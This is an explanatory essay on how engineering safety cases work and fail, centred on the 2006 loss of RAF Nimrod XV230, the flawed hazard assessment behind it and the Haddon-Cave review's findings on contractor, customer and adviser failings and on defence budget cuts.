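# How safety cases fail: the Nimrod review and other lessons

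## What a safety case is and how it can fail

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British organisations write them for nuclear plants, offshore platforms and military aircraft. Operators use the case to decide whether to run the system, and a regulator may use it to decide whether to let them. A bad argument can leave all of them confident in a dangerous system, as happened with the RAF aircraft Nimrod XV230, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 with 14 people on board.

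A widely used definition comes from the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), which engineers cite as Defence Standard 00-056. Under this definition, a safety case is "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", and it must show clearly, convincingly and with valid reasoning that a system is safe for one particular use in one particular environment. It applies only to that use and environment, so a safety case for a boat on coastal patrol doesn't show that the same boat is safe in Arctic ice.

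The safety case is the whole argument plus every test result, analysis and design record behind it. The safety case report summarises the case at one moment. Under the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), officials can approve only the report, not the body of evidence it summarises. The report also has a deadline, because the ministry ties it to the points at which a project needs approval to continue. The ministry kept this link in its *JSP 815 Element 7* (2026).

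The idea of a safety case came from a change in British law. Until 1974, legislators mostly wrote detailed rules for one industry at a time, after accidents. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which followed a review by Lord Robens, instead set goals and let employers work out how to meet them. On 6 July 1988, the North Sea oil platform Piper Alpha exploded and burned, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen led the public inquiry and made 106 recommendations. The first, quoted in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), was that every operator should have to submit a safety case for each of its installations.

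According to the minister's statement in Hansard (1990), government inspectors had visited Piper Alpha regularly and found deficiencies, but Cullen thought the system put too little weight on auditing how the company managed safety. He wanted the operator to do the safety analysis chiefly "to assure itself that its operations are safe", and "only secondarily" to satisfy the regulator. Wendes (1992), who worked on BP's new safety cases, quotes that passage in *One Company's Experience of Formal Safety Assessment* and admits that BP found these priorities hard to keep. BP's engineers had about eight months to finish evacuation studies for 25 installations. Logically, the fire analysis should have come first, but the deadline did not allow it.

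### A worked example

The boat and numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a navy buys a small patrol boat with a diesel generator in a closed bay below deck. Fuel could spray from a cracked hose onto the hot exhaust and ignite. The author of the safety case wants to claim that "fire in this bay is controlled", but first has to define "controlled" because the word is vague.

| Part of the case | In the generator bay |
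|---|---|
| Claim | Any fuel fire goes out within 60 seconds and stays inside the bay |
| Sub-claims | The alarm sounds within 10 seconds; the crew release the extinguisher gas within another 20; the gas puts the fire out within another 30; the walls hold back flames for a full minute |
| Argument | The three steps add up to 60 seconds, and the walls hold for that long |
| Evidence | Detector tests, timed crew drills, an extinguisher trial, a fire test of the wall panels |
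| Assumptions | The door is shut; the fans stop when the alarm sounds; fuel is the only thing in the bay that can burn |

People who write safety cases tend to neglect the argument. The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* from the Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, draws on the safety engineer Tim Kelly's point that an argument needs evidence to support it, and that even a large amount of evidence explains nothing without an argument. The authority therefore wants the argument to come first and the evidence second. People who start from the documents they already have end up with what it calls an "apologetic" case, which makes the best argument those documents can support.

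Evidence also includes things people do. In the authority's example, a pilot's logbook supports a claim about recent practice only if a supervisor keeps checking it. Similarly, a two-year-old record of a fire drill on the patrol boat is evidence about a crew that may since have left.

Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram, commonly in one of two notations. In Goal Structuring Notation, the claim is a "goal" at the top, "strategies" explain how it breaks down into smaller goals, and "solutions" at the bottom point to the evidence, with context and assumptions attached at the side. Claims-Arguments-Evidence has fewer kinds of node and puts the argument between each claim and whatever supports it. *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future* (Stroud, 2026) describes a newer version of Claims-Arguments-Evidence that adds defeaters. A defeater is a specific doubt that, if true, would break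 a step, such as "what if the fans keep running?" Whoever writes the safety case then has to answer that doubt within it.

The notation used in a safety case matters less than who develops the argument. The Military Aviation Authority drew its own example in PowerPoint. It argues that one expert in safety case software will never produce as robust an argument as a team that includes the people who operate and maintain the machine.

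### Rating a hazard, and when to stop reducing it

Each hazard gets an entry in the hazard log, a running record of the project's hazards. The entry describes what could go wrong, how bad and how likely it is, what controls exist and whether anything remains to be done. The entry for the generator fire would stay open until, say, the extinguisher trial was complete.

The rating combines severity and likelihood. The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 4* (2024) sets out five levels of severity, from a single injury that needs first aid ("minor") to several deaths ("critical"), and five of likelihood, from "very unlikely" (below 5%) to "very likely" (above 75%). Together, the two levels place the hazard in one of 25 cells, and the cell determines the response. If the rating is very low, staff keep the controls in place and review them at least once a year. If it is very high, they stop work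 unless an urgent military need justifies continuing and a senior person formally accepts the risk.

A fire beside the crew's bunks is clearly critical, so any dispute will be about likelihood. The likelihood scale is coarse, with one in 25 and one in a million in the same column. The ministry intends this grid for comparing risks across a whole organisation and advises people writing safety cases to calibrate their own scales, for instance per sortie or per round fired. Finer numbers create a different problem, as Wendes warned in 1992, because calculated risks look authoritative and people quickly forget how many assumptions went into them.

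Risks are reduced to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. To show that a risk is ALARP, the person in control of the activity must show that the money, time and effort needed to reduce it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. That person would probably have to add a second extinguisher bottle for £2,000, but probably wouldn't have to rebuild the hull to move the bunks. The test is strictest for the higher risks; near the bottom of the tolerable range, the Ministry of Defence accepts stopping when the cost is somewhat above the benefit. A risk can be ALARP and still be high, so someone must also decide whether it is tolerable at all. Because ALARP leaves some risk, a boat can burn even if its safety case contains no error.

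### Who does what

That decision belongs to the duty holder, the person or organisation legally responsible for the risk, usually the operator. In British defence the duty holder is a named individual. The contractor normally writes the case and keeps it up to date, but the Ministry of Defence's project team owns it. The ministry tells contractors not to write it in isolation from the users.

An independent assessor, whom the ministry calls an Independent Safety Auditor, checks the work. The ministry appoints the auditor so that the contractor does not choose its own examiner. The contractor has to give an auditor reasonable access to the safety information "if one is appointed", which allows for projects without an auditor.

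The regulator decides whether the operator may go ahead. In military aviation, the regulator is a separate organisation within the same ministry that creates the risk. The project remains responsible for safety even after the regulator gives its approval. In civil aviation, the manufacturer, the maintenance company and the airline each make their own part of the safety argument. The Military Aviation Authority thinks this works because airlines fly in stable, well-understood conditions, whereas air forces often do not.

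### Five ways to fail

Sometimes nobody identifies the hazard. Suppose that during a refit, an electrician mounts a lithium battery in the generator bay to run the emergency lights. The extinguisher gas can smother burning fuel but may not stop a battery fire, and nobody tests whether it would because the battery isn't in the hazard log. The Ministry of Defence requires contractors to find all hazards from all credible causes, but only within the "scope of analysis" set by the contract. If the battery came under another contract, each supplier may believe that the other has dealt with the hazard. A reviewer will have trouble spotting this failure on paper because the argument looks complete, even though the last row of the table wrongly assumes that only fuel can burn.

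A claim about the system can be false. The detector gives the alarm within 10 seconds on the manufacturer's bench, but the installer has put it behind a duct, where smoke takes 40 seconds to arrive. The total can now reach 100 seconds. Stroud quotes an international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, which calls an argument valid if true premises would guarantee its conclusion, and sound only if the premises are also true. The argument about the bay is still valid, but it is unsound, and someone has to time the alarm in the real bay to find that out.

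A safety case can also fail when all its evidence is correct but the conclusion does not follow. Engineers ran the extinguisher trial in a sealed steel box, while the real bay has gaps around its pipes through which the gas escapes. They reported the trial accurately, but its result does not show that the extinguisher would work in the bay.

An argument from a clean record often has the same weakness. Suppose five sister boats have each run for ten years without a generator fire, giving fifty boat-years in total. Even if fires happened once every 17 boat-years on average, there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing none in those fifty boat-years. The record is therefore good evidence against frequent fires but poor evidence about rare ones. The Ministry of Defence ranks arguments with such gaps in mind, putting deduction first, extrapolation from evidence second, and expert judgement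 or appeals to custom last.

A safety case can be sound when the duty holder signs the report but no longer describe the boat a year later. Suppose the generator overheats in summer, so the crew prop the door open. In a fire, the gas that should smother it would drift into the passage. Nobody on board may know that the safety argument relied on the door being shut. The ministry wants safety cases to be readily accessible to the workforce, and it lists changes that should prompt a review, including a new role or environment, use beyond the design life, and findings from maintenance or accidents. A change as small as a propped door would prompt a review only if someone noticed it and thought it worth reporting.

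The fifth failure is in acceptance, when a defective case gets past the people whose job was to stop it. The detector behind the duct made a claim false. Accepting that claim was a separate failure, by an assessor, a duty holder or a regulator who could have asked where the detector was. Signatures can hide this failure, because a full page of them may include nobody who checked the 60-second figure. In the Ministry of Defence's procedure, someone who "agrees" a report confirms that it fairly represents the situation as far as they know, and someone who "endorses" it confirms that it meets policy and good practice. Only the person who "authorises" it accepts responsibility.

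The ministry's remedy is for people to challenge the evidence and arguments throughout the system's life "in an attempt to refute them", and to question the whole case if counter-evidence undermines an argument they had accepted. Project deadlines make this harder, and so does confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes.

### Documents with other names

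Many organisations whose systems failed never wrote anything called a safety case. They had certification files, hazard reports or permit applications instead. Names vary even within British defence, where the contractor's part of the safety argument for an aircraft is called a "safety assessment".

The same five questions apply to all of these documents, because people use them all to decide whether a system is safe. Anyone who concludes from such a document that a system is safe is relying on a claim, evidence, assumptions and a reason for thinking that they connect, even if nobody wrote the reason down. Did the authors miss a hazard? Were their statements about the system true? Did the conclusion follow? Did the operators run the system as the authors had assumed? Who accepted the document?

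An engineer who compiles a certification file usually means to show that a design meets a set of rules, and doesn't write down the argument that meeting those rules makes the design safe. That argument is sometimes reasonable. The Ministry of Defence accepts that compliance can be enough, provided the contractor records the argument and the ministry agrees to it. If nobody recorded the argument, a later reader has to reconstruct it and may attribute to the engineers a claim they never made.

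## The loss of Nimrod XV230 and its safety case

Nimrod XV230 had a safety case, completed in March 2005, about eighteen months before the aircraft caught fire. It listed the risk of that kind of fire as tolerable.

The Nimrod MR2 was a maritime patrol aircraft derived from the De Havilland Comet airliner. XV230 was the first Nimrod to enter RAF service, on 2 October 1969. By 2006 it was flying over land, monitoring a NATO offensive west of Kandahar. On 2 September it took off at 09:13 GMT, according to a statement by the Defence Secretary, Des Browne, in BATTLESPACE Updates' *Parliamentary Questions* (2007). Over Afghanistan it refuelled from a Tristar tanker. A fire broke out immediately afterwards, and at first the crew did not know how bad it was because the aircraft had too little fire-warning equipment, according to FlightGlobal's report on the findings of the RAF's Board of Inquiry.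 They made for Kandahar airfield, descending from 23,000 feet to 3,000 feet in about 90 seconds. A Harrier pilot who followed them down saw a wing explode and, a few seconds later, the rest of the aircraft. All 14 people on board died: 12 from the RAF, a Royal Marine and a soldier. The crew could not fight the fire because it was in a part of the aircraft that they could not enter and that had no fire protection, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*.

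Investigators had little evidence because enemy forces near the crash site cut their search short and most of the wreckage later disappeared. They did have photographs and some of the aircraft's recording equipment, which the Board of Inquiry spent seven months studying. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch and the US Air Force Safety Center later confirmed the Board's main conclusions.

In December 2007 Browne commissioned a wider review from Charles Haddon-Cave QC, a barrister known for aviation cases. Its terms of reference, given in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, covered the hazard analysis, the safety case, maintenance and earlier incidents. Haddon-Cave published *The Nimrod Review* on 28 October 2009. He had no statutory powers and worked in Ministry of Defence premises with some of the ministry's staff. *Normalisation of Deviance*,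 in the London Review of Books, nevertheless argues that his conclusions and his readiness to name people left no doubt about his independence.

### How fuel reached a hot pipe

The fire started in the No. 7 Tank Dry Bay, on the right-hand side of the aircraft. A dry bay is a compartment next to a fuel tank and should contain no loose fuel. This one contained fuel pipes and, close beside them, a duct that carried engine air at about 400°C. In the executive summary that appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave traced this arrangement to three pieces of design work over twenty years.

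Hawker Siddeley fitted the cross-feed duct in about 1969. It took hot air from a running engine to start another, so crews could shut engines down in flight and restart them later. According to a brief by the Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE), the duct ran through the bottom of the bay, where fuel could collect, among cramped pipework with many couplings that could leak. If crews had used the duct only to start engines, it would at least have been cold for most of each flight.

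In about 1979, British Aerospace added the Supplementary Conditioning Pack, an extra air-conditioning unit, and fed it with hot air from the same duct. After that, the duct was routinely hot in flight.

In about 1989 the same company fitted permanent equipment for air-to-air refuelling, which gave fuel a new way into the bay. During refuelling, the No. 1 tank could overflow through a relief valve just ahead of the bay. The fuel could then run back along the outside of the fuselage and enter the bay through joints and seals. Inside, it could get into a gap between two types of insulation, soak the material around the hot pipe and ignite.

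An engineer who checked only the refuelling equipment would have found no source of heat in it. The Board of Inquiry found that one factor in the accident was the failure to see the full implications of successive changes to the fuel system. According to FlightGlobal's account of the Board's report, the ministry had not fully recognised the risk from fuel leaks for around two decades.

The Board thought the fuel was equally likely to have come from an overflow from the relief valve or from a leaking coupling in the bay. Haddon-Cave had newer evidence and judged the overflow more likely. He thought a third possibility, in which the duct failed and its hot air damaged a coupling, much less likely than either.

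If the fuel did come from an overflow, probably nothing on the aircraft broke. The valve and the duct both worked as their designers intended, and the RAF had maintained and flown XV230 correctly, as the Military Aviation Authority stresses in its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*. An engineer who checks a design by asking what happens when each part breaks will not find this kind of accident. Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, called the loss "a pure technical failure", but he seems to have meant only that the enemy did not cause it.

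In November 2004, the duct to the conditioning pack ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". The project team did not finish the safety case until four months later, so it could have taken the rupture into account. In *XV230 Chapter 13*, part of his review, he also criticised the fleet's managers because nobody had monitored trends in fuel leaks or analysed the history of duct failures. Without that work, an engineer looking at XV227 would have had trouble telling whether the rupture was a freak event or one in a series.

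### Four years of work

Work on the safety case ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books. It began before September 2002, when the ministry's own rules requiring it came in. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) dated the outsourcing to 2004–05 and described the job as entirely outsourced to the manufacturer. His review is the better source on both points because it gives the longer period and shows that the ministry did the last part itself.

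BAE Systems carried out the first two phases. It was the successor to the companies that had fitted the duct, the conditioning pack and the refuelling equipment, so its engineers were assessing their predecessors' designs. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod Integrated Project Team, which managed the aircraft's support in service, carried out the third phase. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

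When BAE Systems handed over its work, it had left 40% of the hazards "Open", meaning work on them remained, and 30% "Unclassified", meaning they had no risk rating. Hazard H73, the fire hazard from the cross-feed duct, was both, so the two groups overlapped and their percentages can't be added.

A hazard log can reasonably contain open entries, and one for a forty-year-old design with none might deserve more suspicion. Haddon-Cave condemned how BAE Systems presented the work. He found that at handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the project team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had completed the task properly, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. For many of these, its engineers had only vaguely recommended "further work".

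The customer could have discovered from BAE Systems' reports that the assessment of some hazards was unfinished, but Haddon-Cave found that the project team had not read them carefully. QinetiQ's representatives signed off the work without having read any of the reports, and the company had sent someone inadequately briefed to the critical meeting. In his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave said the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

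The project team then had to rate the hazards that BAE Systems had left unfinished. Air Commodore George Baber, who had led the team, told the inquest in 2008 that hazards were identified and categorised at a meeting in August 2004, according to a BBC report posted in the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*. The team rated H73 "Tolerable". Haddon-Cave called the basis for its ratings of the outstanding risks "manifestly inadequate, flawed and unrealistic".

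Few people who worked with the aircraft ever saw the safety case. Anyone who wanted full access had to use a particular computer terminal at BAE Systems' site in Chadderton. Aircrew and engineers at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' home base, had taken no part in writing it, and very few knew it existed.

### Hazard H73 against the aircraft

The Military Aviation Authority's manual compares the safety case with the real aircraft. The comparison deals with fire in the same bay and from the same duct as H73, though it does not use that number.

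| What the authors of the safety case wrote | What was true of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the bay | The bay had neither |
| The cross-feed duct was in use only during engine start | Crews routinely used it throughout flight, to supply the conditioning pack |
| Insulation kept the surface of the ducting cooler than the air inside | Some ducting had no insulation, and elsewhere there were gaps or worn material |
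| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings on operational aircraft leaked about once a fortnight |

In the terms of the patrol boat example, the argument was valid but unsound. The four claims would have made a respectable argument if they had all been true. Fuel would hardly ever escape, and if it did, the duct would usually be cold. If the duct was hot, the insulation would keep the fuel off the hottest metal. If a fire started anyway, the suppression system would put it out.

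It was also less protected against error than it appeared. An author who believes that a fire system covers the bay has less reason to worry about the exact temperature of a pipe. The authority similarly argues that the suppression system seemed so convincing a barrier that it could discourage anyone from thinking harder about the fire.

All four mistakes made the aircraft look safer than it was, as one would expect from people who already believed it was safe. But the pattern is weaker evidence of that belief than it seems, because the authority was explaining a fatal accident and had no reason to list mistakes that made the aircraft look more dangerous.

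None of the four errors would have been hard to catch. Someone looking into the open bay could have checked for the fire system and for gaps in the insulation. A Nimrod crew member could have explained when the duct was hot, and a maintainer could have said how often couplings leaked. The authority attributes the error about the duct to a lack of input from operators, and the error about leaks partly to a lack of input from maintainers. Air Chief Marshal Sir Clive Loader, who headed Air Command, reached much the same view after the Board of Inquiry. He wanted air and ground crews involved in any review of the Nimrod Safety Case because they knew most about how the aircraft flew and had the greatest personal interest in its safety.

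Besides containing false claims, the safety case did not identify the danger from the most likely source of the fuel, the relief valve just ahead of the bay. People who worked on the aircraft already knew from experience that fuel could escape there during refuelling and re-enter the fuselage further back.

A correct entry for H73 would probably have saved XV230 even if the safety case had still omitted the overflow, because fuel from an overflow or a leaking coupling needed the same hot pipe to ignite it. After the accident, according to a Ministry of Defence statement, the RAF immediately turned off possible ignition sources wherever it could, including the hot-air pipe. It could have done this earlier, though it would have lost whatever the conditioning pack provided. This is good evidence for Haddon-Cave's conclusion that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss, though people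 still dispute parts of his findings. The ministry took longer to deal with the fuel, suspending air-to-air refuelling only in November 2007, after another Nimrod, XV235, had a similar leak and landed safely.

### How wrong the leak figure was

The safety case stated that "from in-service data" the potential for fuel pipe leakage was "improbable". But the service data that the Military Aviation Authority takes from the review show 30 coupling leaks a year in 1988 and one a fortnight, or about 26 a year, by 2006. The 1988 figure was already 13 years old when work on the safety case began.

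Comparing 26 leaks a year with one in a million flying hours requires the fleet's annual flying hours, which the authority does not give. The fleet's size sets an upper limit. There were 18 aircraft in 2008, according to Irwin Mitchell's *Nimrod fuel leaks exceed 300 mark* (2008). If all 18 had flown day and night for a year without landing, they would have logged 157,680 hours, with a leak about every 6,000 hours. Even at that impossible maximum, leaks would have been about 165 times as frequent as the safety case implied.

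Real aircraft spend most of their time on the ground. If each Nimrod flew 500 hours a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the fleet would log 9,000 hours a year, with a leak about every 350 hours, and the rating would be wrong by a factor of about 2,900. The factor would be larger still if the one-a-fortnight figure counted only leaks on aircraft deployed on operations, since those aircraft flew only some of the fleet's hours.

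There is a more charitable way to read the rating. Its authors may have meant one leak per million hours for each coupling, rather than for each aircraft, and the authority's account does not settle which. In that case the number of couplings matters too:

*Factor of error = 26,000,000 ÷ (fleet flying hours per year × couplings per aircraft)*

With 9,000 hours and an assumed 100 couplings on each aircraft, the factor falls from 2,900 to 29. For the rating to be right, each Nimrod would have needed nearly 2,900 couplings. The size of the error therefore depends on numbers missing from the published comparison, but the rating was much too low under any plausible assumptions.

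Later counts suggest the same thing, although they are not counts of leaking couplings. Irwin Mitchell, the solicitors for the 14 families, reported that the ministry had recorded more than 300 fuel leaks between the accident and July 2008. An earlier figure of 111 included only leaks from tanks inside the fuselage. The RAF had also increased its inspections after the accident, so one would expect it to find more leaks.

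Baber told the inquest that his team and BAE Systems had graded an explosion in the dry bay as "improbable", and that a higher grade would have led to further action, Army Technology reported. He also said that putting fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot air pipe was a "fundamental design flaw". He was right, but the flaw had been there for decades, and the hazard assessment was the team's chance to find it.

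### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave attributed the many errors to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believed this had little reason to treat the safety case as an investigation, so they wrote down what they thought they already knew. They could see an open hazard as unfinished paperwork, and "further work" as something that could wait until after the sign-off.

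Like the record of the five sister boats, the Nimrod's thirty years of flying were poor evidence about rare disasters. The aircraft had carried the duct, the conditioning pack and the permanent refuelling equipment together only since about 1989, so when BAE Systems began work in 2001, only about 12 of those years were relevant to the combination that probably destroyed XV230. The aircraft's use and condition had also changed over time. In his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave pointed to the heavy use of the fleet from the late 1990s, over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, and to the growing maintenance problems of an ageing aircraft whose retirement date kept changing.

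The Military Aviation Authority lists three Nimrod losses before XV230. XV256 lost several engines after bird strikes, and XV239 stalled too low to recover. On the third aircraft, XW666, electrical and mechanical failures punctured a fuel tank and led to a fire that the crew could not put out, and they ditched in the sea. The causes were different from those of XV230, but the fleet had already lost an aircraft to an uncontrollable fuel fire when people began to cite its record as evidence of safety.

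### Contractor, customer and adviser

Haddon-Cave criticised each of the three organisations for different failings. He found that BAE Systems had planned, managed and carried out its phases of the safety case poorly, rushing the work and cutting corners. His finding about disclosure was more serious, because poor analysis need not involve dishonesty. He said that this conduct raised questions about the company's ethical culture.

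The project team's failings began before BAE Systems delivered anything. Its managers gave the safety case to a relatively junior person without adequate supervision. They did not follow their own safety management plan or ensure that operators were properly involved. Haddon-Cave concluded that the team had "outsourced its thinking". The team was also working during years of defence cuts and reorganisation, which he counted among the causes of the accident.

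The team also failed to appoint a proper independent safety adviser to audit the safety case. QinetiQ had the title of independent adviser but never clarified its role. Its staff signed off without checking whether BAE Systems had rated the risks appropriately or included evidence that the controls worked. Haddon-Cave found that this sign-off went against the relevant regulations and standards.

BAE Systems hid the open hazards, but the project team shares the blame. If BAE Systems' staff had been frank in 2004, the team might have refused to accept the work. When the team later rated the outstanding hazards itself, it must have known about them, so BAE Systems' silence can't explain why it still decided that H73 was tolerable. Haddon-Cave held both organisations substantially responsible and gave QinetiQ a share. He placed primary responsibility for the safety case on eight individuals: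 three at BAE Systems, three in the project team and two at QinetiQ.

### What the organisations said in reply

In March 2009, after relatives of two of the dead had sued, the Ministry of Defence admitted in High Court papers that XV230 had not been airworthy and that its own breach of duty had caused the accident. When the review came out that October, the ministry apologised again and acknowledged that Haddon-Cave had identified "key areas where we have failed in our duty".

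The companies' first responses were more guarded. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* quotes their emailed statements. QinetiQ said it wanted time to digest the report before replying in detail, and promised to learn from all of it. BAE Systems said, "The cause of the accident will never finally be determined."

The source of the fuel is uncertain, since most of the wreckage is gone and the Board of Inquiry and Haddon-Cave did not fully agree about it. But Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the hot duct ignited the fuel, and each possible source leads to that duct. The uncertainty also does not affect whether the bay had a fire suppression system or how many hazards BAE Systems had left open.

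## Budget cuts and reorganisation behind the Nimrod failure

Haddon-Cave blamed people by name for the safety case, but he also thought the Ministry of Defence had made it hard for them to do the job well. In Chapter 13 of his review, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, he argues that eight years of savings targets and reorganisation weakened the ministry's control of airworthiness (whether its aircraft were safe to fly), and that this was a significant cause of the loss of XV230.

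### The warning in 1998

In 1997, two senior RAF officers asked the Inspectorate of Flight Safety to review the Nimrod fleet. On 24 July 1998, the review team reported that it had found too few staff, declining experience, poor morale and a smaller share of aircraft fit to fly, while the force tried to keep up its old level of activity. The team called this getting "a quart out of a pint pot". It traced most of its concerns to a conflict between shrinking resources and steady or growing demands, and asked for "highly attentive management".

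At a meeting that September, officials dismissed these concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". A brief the next month referred to "crewroom gossip/whinges". Haddon-Cave thought the team had been prescient, and he heard many of the same worries at RAF Kinloss ten years later. The passages he quotes are about staffing and management, so acting on them would not by itself have revealed the hot duct.

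### The savings targets

The Strategic Defence Review of 1998 set out to reorganise the ministry and save money. In April 2000 the ministry merged the logistics branches of the three armed services into one Defence Logistics Organisation of about 43,000 people, which included the Nimrod project team. Its first head, General Sir Sam Cowan, set a "Strategic Goal" of reducing output costs by 20%, or £1.863 billion, by 2005/06. This came on top of a 3% real-terms cut in the defence budget over three years and assumed efficiency savings of 3% a year for four years, which compound to about 11%. According to Haddon-Cave, the ministry deducted each year's expected savings at the start of the year.

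Cowan told the review that the 20% figure came "entirely from me" and could have been 15% or 25%. He had not assessed the risks of the programme as a whole. In his defence, he said the figure was an aspiration, it did not cut any team's budget, and staff would assess the risk of each measure as it came up. Haddon-Cave rejected this. Cowan's distinction between costs and budgets has some merit, because the £1.863 billion target was about 40% of the £4.6 billion in cash that the organisation started with, so it probably included costs such as depreciation. But people still acted as if they had to cut spending. By mid-2002 the organisation had launched over 900 cost-reduction initiatives, and one former project team leader called overspending "a heinous crime".

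By 2002 the organisation had achieved only 5.6% of the 20% target. It accepted advice from the consultants McKinsey to cut staff by 20–40%. It launched a new change programme in September 2002, folded it into another in April 2004 and began a further restructuring in 2005. Meanwhile, Britain went to war in Afghanistan and Iraq, and delays to the Nimrod's replacement kept the old aircraft flying beyond its planned retirement.

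Air Chief Marshal Sir Malcolm Pledger, who succeeded Cowan in September 2002, admitted that he had "no idea" whether the organisation could meet the target, but he sped up the programme anyway. His plan required every project team to reduce its total cost of ownership by 10% by March 2004 and by another 10% a year later. The organisation's 2003 business plan listed 12 top-level risks, none of them about safety. According to its safety report for that year, nobody had compromised airworthiness, but teams had lacked the money for some modifications that would have improved it.

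### Safety posts and checks that disappeared

Haddon-Cave lists ten changes that weakened the airworthiness system.

| Function | What it had done | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Chief Engineer RAF | Took overall responsibility for the airworthiness of every RAF fleet | The ministry abolished the post in 2000 |
| Full airworthiness audits and "Support Authority Reviews" | Auditors sampled engineers' decisions; the Chief Engineer cross-questioned the officers in charge of each aircraft type | The reviews stopped, and full audits became rare until late 2005 |
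| Fixed Wing Airworthiness Management Group | Monitored equipment safety across the fleets | The chair fell from the Chief Engineer to a group captain by January 2004, and officials discussed abolishing the group |
| Technical support for aircraft teams | Analysed faults and maintenance trends | The ministry merged it with land and sea support in 2004 and cut staff |
| Senior engineering posts | Kept qualified engineers in the chain of command | Non-engineers took many of them; Kinloss lost its head of engineering in about 2005 |
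| Inspectorate of Flight Safety | Inspected RAF stations and reviewed aircraft | A joint-service body with narrower powers absorbed it in April 2002 |
| Strike Command's Role Office | Analysed incident trends and advised on airworthiness | The RAF largely wound it down in about 2005 |
| Two-star tier of delegation | Put an officer of air vice-marshal's rank between project team leaders and the head of logistics | The ministry removed it on 1 April 2005 |
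| RAF engineering policy post | Wrote policy and reviewed team leaders' airworthiness standards | It survived a plan to abolish it but later moved into a corporate services department |
| Airworthiness as a separate discipline | Kept aviation specialists in charge of aviation safety | Managers increasingly treated it as one part of health, safety, environment and fire risk |

This list includes the body that gave the 1998 warning. It also includes several changes that came too late to affect the safety case, which the project team finished in March 2005. Baber, the team's leader, told Haddon-Cave that he felt "abandoned" when the two-star tier above him was removed, but that happened in April 2005. At most, its removal made it less likely that someone would catch the mistake in the 17 months before the accident.

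The loss of the Chief Engineer, his reviews and the inspectorate came early enough to matter. The 2004 cuts to fault analysis may also have come early enough, since they made it harder for project teams to spot trends in faults such as the fuel leaks that the safety case understated.

### From the savings target to hazard H73

The causal argument is that savings targets and reorganisation took up managers' attention while the ministry removed people who might have noticed that safety was suffering. The distracted managers left a junior colleague to run the safety case, and nobody checked the result properly.

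There is good evidence that managers were distracted. In November 2003, Baber's superior wrote him a letter of delegation setting out his responsibilities, which heavily emphasised the change programme and left airworthiness to the last of its 31 paragraphs. Baber had an obvious interest in telling the review that business had displaced safety, but the letter predates the accident by almost three years. Wing Commander Michael Eagles, who was supposed to manage production of the safety case, was busy negotiating support contracts. But in December 2004 Baber successfully argued for keeping the airworthiness management group, because airworthiness should have "primacy in all that we do". He also had two wars to support, an ageing aircraft to keep in service and the Battle of Britain Memorial Flight to look after. Haddon-Cave doesn't separate the effect of the savings from the effect of everything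 else, and doing so is probably impossible.

Oversight of the team was thin. The two-star officer above Baber oversaw about 25 project teams. Baber's immediate managers from 2002 were a navigator, a supply officer and a pilot, and he first reported to an engineer in 2005. He was also his own project engineer, so he was supposed to insist on safety while being responsible for delivering on time and within budget.

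It is much less clear that more oversight would have helped. In February 2004, auditors called the team's safety management system "comprehensive and robust (albeit probably expensive)". In September 2005, six months after the team had finished a safety case that rated H73 as tolerable, auditors praised how well it managed the data in its hazard log. Audits in this period mostly checked procedures, whereas the Chief Engineer's auditors had also sampled real decisions. But the Nimrod had carried its dangerous combination of equipment since about 1989, and the danger evidently remained through about ten years under the Chief Engineer's system, which is a reason to doubt that the old posts alone would have saved XV230.

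According to The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash*, Haddon-Cave found that Eagles had delegated the safety case "wholesale" to a civilian safety manager who lacked the experience for it. He also found that Eagles had failed to use "the resources available to him" in the team. If the team included more experienced people, a shortage of staff does not explain the delegation, though distraction still might.

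The ministry's savings programme explains least about why nobody checked the work, because two of the three organisations involved were companies outside it. BAE Systems' decision to hide the open hazards needs another explanation. Reorganisation does help explain why QinetiQ's role was vague. In December 2002, Advantage Technical Consulting warned the ministry that people disagreed about whether the "A" in "ISA", the independent safety role, stood for advisor, assessor, assurer or auditor. The consultancy attributed such inconsistencies largely to resources.

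A rival explanation is that people believed the Nimrod was "safe anyway", so even a team with plenty of time might have treated the safety case as a formality. This belief and the lack of time most likely reinforced each other, since busy people tend to neglect the work they think matters least.

### Pressure without accidents, and pressure as an excuse

Dozens of other project teams worked under the same savings targets, and most of them had no comparable disaster, so pressure alone wasn't enough to cause one. It could still have made a bad safety case more likely, but measuring that would require comparing the safety cases of teams under more and less pressure, which Chapter 13 doesn't do. Studies of several accidents have the same gap, because they include only cases that went wrong and so can't show how often the same pressures do no harm. The University of Bristol's *Minimising the Risks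 of Major Industrial Accidents*, for example, covers 12 serious events, including the Nimrod crash, and places the contributing factors in "a complex network of causes".

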